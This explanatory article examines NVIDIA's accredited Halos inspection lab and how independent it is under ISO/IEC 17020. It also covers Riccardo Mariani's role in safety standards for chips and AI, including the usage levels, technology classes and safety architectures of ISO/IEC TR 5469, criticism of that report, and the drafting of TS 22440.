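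ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) lists document review as the inspectors' method in every field. For most fields, the inspectors compare the documents with NVIDIA's own safety manuals and integration requirements, which NVIDIA based on standards such as ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. The entries on AI safety and United Nations vehicle regulations refer directly to outside rules. NVIDIA said in January 2025 that it expected to add testing, but the June 2025 scope includes none.

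Inspection therefore covers less than certification. The lab might confirm that the robot's designers connected the chip's fault alarms to a circuit that cuts power to the motors, as the manual requires. An outside certifier also has to check whether the motors stop soon enough, whether the brakes hold and whether the designers overlooked a hazard. NVIDIA acknowledges that final certification "remains a separate assessment", but it calls products that pass its own inspection "Halos Certified", which buyers could easily mistake for the outside certificate.

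### How independent is the lab?

ANAB lists the lab as a "Type C (second party) body" under ISO/IEC 17020:2012, the international standard for inspection bodies, as it did when it first granted accreditation on 2 January 2025. A second party, unlike a third party, has an interest in the product, as a buyer might. The lab is therefore not independent in the standard's strict sense, although NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* advertises "independent inspection".

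The 2012 standard has three types of inspection body. A Type A body must be independent of the parties involved, and neither it nor the company it belongs to may design, make, supply, buy or use the kind of item it inspects. A Type B body inspects only for its own parent organisation. A Type C body may work for outside customers even if it has ties that would disqualify it from Type A. ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), guidance from the global association of accreditation bodies, treats the Type A bans as absolute, so a company cannot satisfy them by managing its conflicts of interest.

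NVIDIA benefits when a partner passes, because each one is a customer for its platform. Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, interpreted the robot launch as a commercial strategy. NVIDIA also knows its chips better than any outside inspector could, and it has a reason to be strict, because an accident caused by a badly integrated chip would damage its reputation.

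A second concern is that, according to 杨's report on the June 2026 launch, NVIDIA engineers would check robots before the makers applied for certification and help with engineering changes where necessary. ILAC counts consultancy on the design of inspected items as a conflicting activity. The arrangement could still be acceptable for a Type C body if different people did the two jobs, but 杨 does not describe how NVIDIA separates them. Mariani both drives Halos and is listed on the accreditation as the lab's contact. This links the programme closely to its inspection lab, but does not show that he inspects products or overrules inspectors.

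The main reply is that independence and impartiality are different requirements. ILAC stresses that Types A and C must meet the same rules on impartiality and competence. Both must identify pressures that could bias their judgement and show how they control them. ANAB (2026) describes its accreditation as independent verification that the lab works competently, consistently and impartially. Accreditation is a meaningful check on the lab's procedures, but ANAB does not repeat the inspections or certify the robots.

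Outside certifiers provide the other safeguard. European Accreditation (2016), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, explains that each certification scheme decides which types of inspection body it will accept. The certifier must show that any outside help it uses meets the scheme's independence requirements. An agency can therefore refuse the lab's findings or recheck them.

How much protection this gives depends on how often agencies do so. NVIDIA promises partners lower costs because they "don't need to reevaluate the platform from scratch". Reusing TÜV SÜD's or TÜV Rheinland's assessment of the platform is reasonable, since neither company belongs to NVIDIA. Reusing the lab's judgement of the partner's integration is riskier, because the customer is then relying on the platform's seller. An inspector who checks a product against NVIDIA's manual may also miss a mistake in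 the manual. NVIDIA does not report how many products its inspectors have rejected or how often outside agencies have disagreed with them. Those numbers would be better evidence of how independent the lab is than its accreditation type.

The accreditation expires on 2 January 2027, and the standard has already changed. The new edition replaces Types B and C with a single category, "Type non-A", according to iTeh Standards' *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020*. NATA, Australia's accreditation body, explains the rules for that category in its *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026). The organisation must separate responsibility for inspection from its other activities, and the same person may not design and inspect the same item unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows it and the results do not suffer. If the lab stays in-house at NVIDIA, it will most likely move into this category when ANAB applies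 the new edition.

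## What has Mariani contributed to safety standards for chips and AI?

Mariani led the work on the part of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, that explains how to apply it to chips. He also chairs an IEEE committee on functional-safety standards and co-edited ISO/IEC TR 5469, the first international report on using AI in safety functions. TR 5469 helps engineers judge which uses of AI existing standards can cover, but it contains no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them and was still a draft in autumn 2026.

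### Standards for chips

The first edition of ISO 26262 set targets for complete vehicle systems, so chip designers had to work out for themselves what these meant for a processor or a memory. Mariani and two colleagues had described the same gap in IEC 61508 in 2007. Part 11, "Guidelines on application of ISO 26262 to semiconductors", was published in 2018 and, as its title indicates, is intended to fill this gap. Mariani led this part, according to a speaker biography that ISO/IEC published for a workshop in June 2024. The guidelines help engineers apply the rest of the standard to a chip but do not replace the ASIL targets.

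IEEE 2851 defines a common data format for safety analysis results. The designer of a processor core works out its failure rates and diagnostic coverage, the chipmaker uses those figures in its own analysis, and the carmaker uses the chipmaker's. If their software tools store the results differently, someone has to convert them at each step and may introduce mistakes. In their 2022 slides, Egawa and Mariani listed the standard as P2851, where the P marks a project still in development, next to the IEEE Computer Society's Functional Safety Standards Committee, which Mariani chairs.

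Mariani was First Vice President of the IEEE Computer Society, most likely in 2022. The 2024 biography says he "is 2022 First VP", but the present tense is probably left over from an older version. He also received the 2021 Ron Waxman Meritorious Service Award from DASC, IEEE's committee for standards in electronic design software.

Mariani's clearest contribution to IEC 61508 is an indirect one through TR 5469, which he and Egawa developed in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508. That team had a task force on AI. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a 2022 KAN article by André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of the German institute IFA, explains that TR 5469 was needed because IEC 61508 had no usable information on AI and there were no plans to add any in the revision then under way.

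### What TR 5469 covers

ISO and IEC published the report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), in January 2024. India adopted it unchanged that June as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). Takashi Egawa of Japan and Mariani edited the report, according to Filip's *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024).

Conventional safety software follows a written specification, and engineers can check the program against it line by line. A neural network learns from examples, and nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian. Some safety standards therefore forbid AI altogether. TR 5469 covers three ways of using it:

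- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that decides when a robot must stop.
- A conventional safety function that guards an AI-controlled machine, such as a bumper switch that cuts the power to a robot steered by AI.
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

The report then grades each use by how directly the AI can affect safety.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
| --- | --- |
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make decisions automatically |
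| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
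| D | Is outside the safety function and isolated so that it cannot affect it |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology fully under existing standards. Class II technology needs methods beyond those standards, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody yet knows of adequate methods. One system can contain several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained network is in Class II or III.

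Existing standards are sufficient for Class I at any level, and for any class at level D. Class II technology at the other levels needs additional requirements, which engineers work out case by case. TR 5469 has no solution for Class III at those levels.

Which level applies can be a matter of judgement. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that helps operators understand where leaking gas will spread. The paper assigns the AI system to level D because a separate, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. Level C seems at least as plausible, since a wrong prediction could change what the operators do and therefore how often the shutdown is needed.

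### A robot that must stop for people

One of the examples in TR 5469 is a driverless platform that carries materials around a warehouse. Its protective stop works as follows:

1. Cameras around the robot send images to a neural network.
2. The network produces a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows.
3. Conventional software turns the depth image into a three-dimensional view.
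4. A second conventional program checks whether the view shows a safety violation, such as a person too close to the robot.
5. If it does, the program sends a stop signal to the motor.

Existing standards cover everything except the network and its depth image, which need new methods. These two are at level A1 because their output can trigger or prevent a stop without human involvement, and the report puts them in Class II.

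For Class II, TR 5469 recommends listing the properties the AI needs and then finding methods and acceptance criteria for each one. Engineers do this for three stages: collecting data, learning from it, and producing outputs. One property is verifiability, which requires a definition of a correct output. The report gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows what such a definition might look like. Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to process an image and send the signal, and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared:

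stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres

If the robot has to stop for anyone within 1.5 metres, the network can overestimate the distance to a standing worker by at most 25% (1.5 / 1.2). With an error of 30%, the robot would not react until the worker was 1.15 metres away, which is too late. The engineers also need to measure this error on the pixels that show the worker, because the average error over the whole image could be very small even if the error on those few pixels was large.

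TR 5469 recommends deriving the amount of test data from the target failure rate and the required confidence. If the network makes no dangerous errors in *n* independent scenes, engineers can be 95% confident that its rate of such errors is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 scenes without a dangerous error. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test, so new lighting or unfamiliar work clothes could invalidate it, a problem the report calls domain shift.

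Random hardware faults are a smaller concern. The report cites research showing that flipped bits seldom affect the output of deep neural networks. It suggests checking this by injecting faults into a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

### Back-up, supervision and redundancy

No test can rule out every error, so TR 5469 also describes three architectures that limit the harm an error can do.

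In a *back-up* architecture, a monitor checks the AI's behavior and switches to a simpler, conventional action when it detects a possible error. The warehouse robot might cut power to its motors if the camera images looked very different from its training data. The monitor in NVIDIA's Halos forklift example similarly restores the onboard safety system. Errors are hard to detect because networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, and a monitor that relies on that confidence would miss them.

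*Supervision* leaves the AI in control but keeps it within safe limits. A conventional program could calculate the robot's highest safe speed from laser scanner readings and override the AI whenever it exceeded that speed. The limit has to allow for momentum, because a robot that starts braking at the edge of the danger zone will slide into it. With the figures above, a robot 0.6 metres from an obstacle could travel at no more than about 0.96 metres per second. If the limits are too tight, the AI adds nothing, because the robot does what the limiter would have done anyway.

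*Redundancy* combines several AI systems, for example by majority vote. Suppose each of three networks misses one person in 1,000. If their errors were independent, at least two would miss the same person about once in 330,000 cases. If a tenth of each network's misses were common to all three, that rate would rise to about once in 10,000. TR 5469 therefore recommends diversity, with different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. Mariani had criticised lockstep processors for lacking diversity.

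In their 2022 slides, Egawa and Mariani presented redundancy as the option for cases where neither a back-up nor safe limits were available. The published report dropped that order of preference and allows engineers to combine the three architectures or use only one. This seems to overrate redundancy, because three networks can all misread an unusual scene, while a power cut works whatever the scene contains.

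### Mariani's views on AI safety

Mariani's opinions are hard to separate from the committee's. The slides state that "there is limited guidance" on designing functionally safe AI systems and on using AI in functions that affect safety. The introduction to TR 5469 has almost the same sentence, with "information" in place of "guidance". The wording could have come from Mariani, Egawa or another member of the committee. Steimers and Bömer independently made the same point about IEC 61508. The slides also list other efforts, many of them for cars or aircraft, so guidance was scarcest in general industry.

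The slides' argument about testing also appears in nearly identical language in TR 5469, so although Mariani clearly endorsed it by presenting it, that does not make it his own idea. According to the slides, simulation is an effective and objective way to demonstrate performance because engineers can run carefully chosen stress tests. Physical tests cover far fewer situations, but they show whether the simulation matches reality and can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. They also capture effects that are difficult to simulate, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop.

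At the June 2024 workshop, he and Peter Deussen gave a talk on impact assessment as a link between AI management systems and functional safety. The talk suggests he is interested in how companies govern AI as well as how they build it. His quoted remarks about Halos are more clearly his own, but they concern NVIDIA's products.

### Criticism of TR 5469

Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues investigated TR 5469 in a conference paper presented in Turin in November 2025, and gave the bluntest verdict in its title, *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*. Earlier critics made more specific objections.

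Steimers and Bömer objected to the technology classes while the report was still a draft. A technology's class depends on whether existing standards can deal with it, not on the technology's own features, but those standards hardly address AI, which was the reason for writing the report. They suggested basing the classes on the report's own chapter on properties such as transparency and robustness. The published version kept the definitions, and its examples show the weakness. The warehouse robot's network is in Class II because the report's authors could list methods for each property they wanted, and no network had to pass a test. The report also sets no clear threshold for when the available methods are poor enough to put a technology in Class III.

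They also pointed out that usage levels do not account for how dangerous the whole machine is. A network that stops a light trolley and one that stops a heavy forklift could both be at level A1. This problem is less serious, because engineers must still determine the safety integrity level separately, and TR 5469 does not lower it for AI.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, concluded that TR 5469 does not address adaptive control adequately. Ladkin quoted a passage that divided AI into a model that stores knowledge and an algorithm that consults it, and treated the algorithm much like ordinary software. Ladkin compared the report with adaptive flight control on an MD-11 airliner, which NASA flew in the 1990s using engine thrust alone. The pilots used their normal controls, and a neural network translated their inputs into thrust commands and kept learning during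 the flight. The network was both the part that learned and the controller, so a wrong command from it could have caused a crash.

The quoted passage comes from a draft. The published report instead describes AI as a model whose parameters usually come from training. Ladkin's conclusion still mostly holds, but for a different reason. At levels A1 to C, the table that combines classes and levels allows only learning during development, which excludes a controller that learns in flight. Elsewhere the report is less strict and only advises considering such systems "very carefully" at those levels.

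In the mailing-list post *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, Ladkin (2022) raised a problem that also affects ordinary networks. Researchers at Cambridge had shown that presenting the same training data in a different order can produce networks that behave differently. A good test result for one network is therefore weak evidence about a retrained version. TR 5469 does call for renewed validation when developers train a system in repeated cycles.

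### Will TS 22440 fix the problems?

One reply to the critics is that TR 5469 is purely informative, so nobody has to follow it, and that it was intended as a basis for later documents with requirements. Ladkin anticipated the first point, arguing that courts and other outsiders treat IEC documents as evidence of good professional practice whether or not they contain requirements. A manufacturer could therefore cite TR 5469 after an accident.

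TS 22440 is a better example of Mariani's contribution, if the committees finish it. A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it in three parts, according to BSI, the British standards body. ISO and IEC first planned a single document, then registered the separate parts on 6 May 2024.

| Part | Content | Latest listed stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TS 22440-1 | Requirements | New project, May 2024 |
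| TS 22440-2 | Guidance | New project, May 2024 |
| TS 22440-3 | Examples of application | Committee draft, comments closed April 2026 |

The dates for Parts 1 and 2 come from catalogue entries for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* and may be out of date. The October 2026 hydrogen paper describes TS 22440 as a committee draft without distinguishing between the parts. Part 1 matters most for the criticisms, and its direction was still under discussion in June 2026, when Reynolds & Moore (2026) advertised a webinar on the draft. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, engineers will have to use it with existing functional-safety standards, so it will not be a complete set of rules for AI.

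Some manufacturers want such rules. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, but in future might have to explain why they had not used AI that could have prevented an accident. He also complained that people "put some data into a system and cheer" if it behaves well. He wanted AI developers to adopt basic safety management, such as tracking requirements and controlling versions, and said that the TS 22440 group was moving in this direction.

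### An NVIDIA executive writing standards

Mariani is convenor (leader) of ISO and IEC working groups on functional safety and AI, while NVIDIA sells chips and software that the resulting standards will affect. He was an editor of TR 5469, and David Filip was convenor of the working group responsible for it.

TR 5469's examples of AI software include NVIDIA's CUDA, cuDNN and TensorRT, and its car example mentions DriveNet, a name that NVIDIA uses for one of its perception networks. The report also names products from Google and Intel, and states that naming a product is not an endorsement. These tools are widely used, so their presence is weak evidence of bias.

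The classification scheme could matter more commercially. It treats hardware and software libraries as largely covered by existing standards, which gives a company like NVIDIA a familiar route to certifying its platform and leaves the harder questions about trained networks to whoever builds them. This division is technically sensible, and NVIDIA still faces those harder questions because it trains driving networks too.

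National standards bodies comment on drafts and vote on them, so a convenor or editor cannot approve a document alone. These bodies had until the end of August 2022 to comment on a draft of TR 5469, and they voted on the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), from 6 October to 1 December 2023. An openly self-serving passage would have had to get past experts from many countries, some employed by NVIDIA's competitors.

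These rules do more to block bad text than to balance who writes it. Filip reported that another document from the same working group passed by 28 votes to one, with 11 of the 40 voters abstaining. A project on the robustness of neural networks had to cancel two meetings because nobody had contributed anything. When few people write, those whose employers give them time to do so have a lot of influence over what everyone else votes on.
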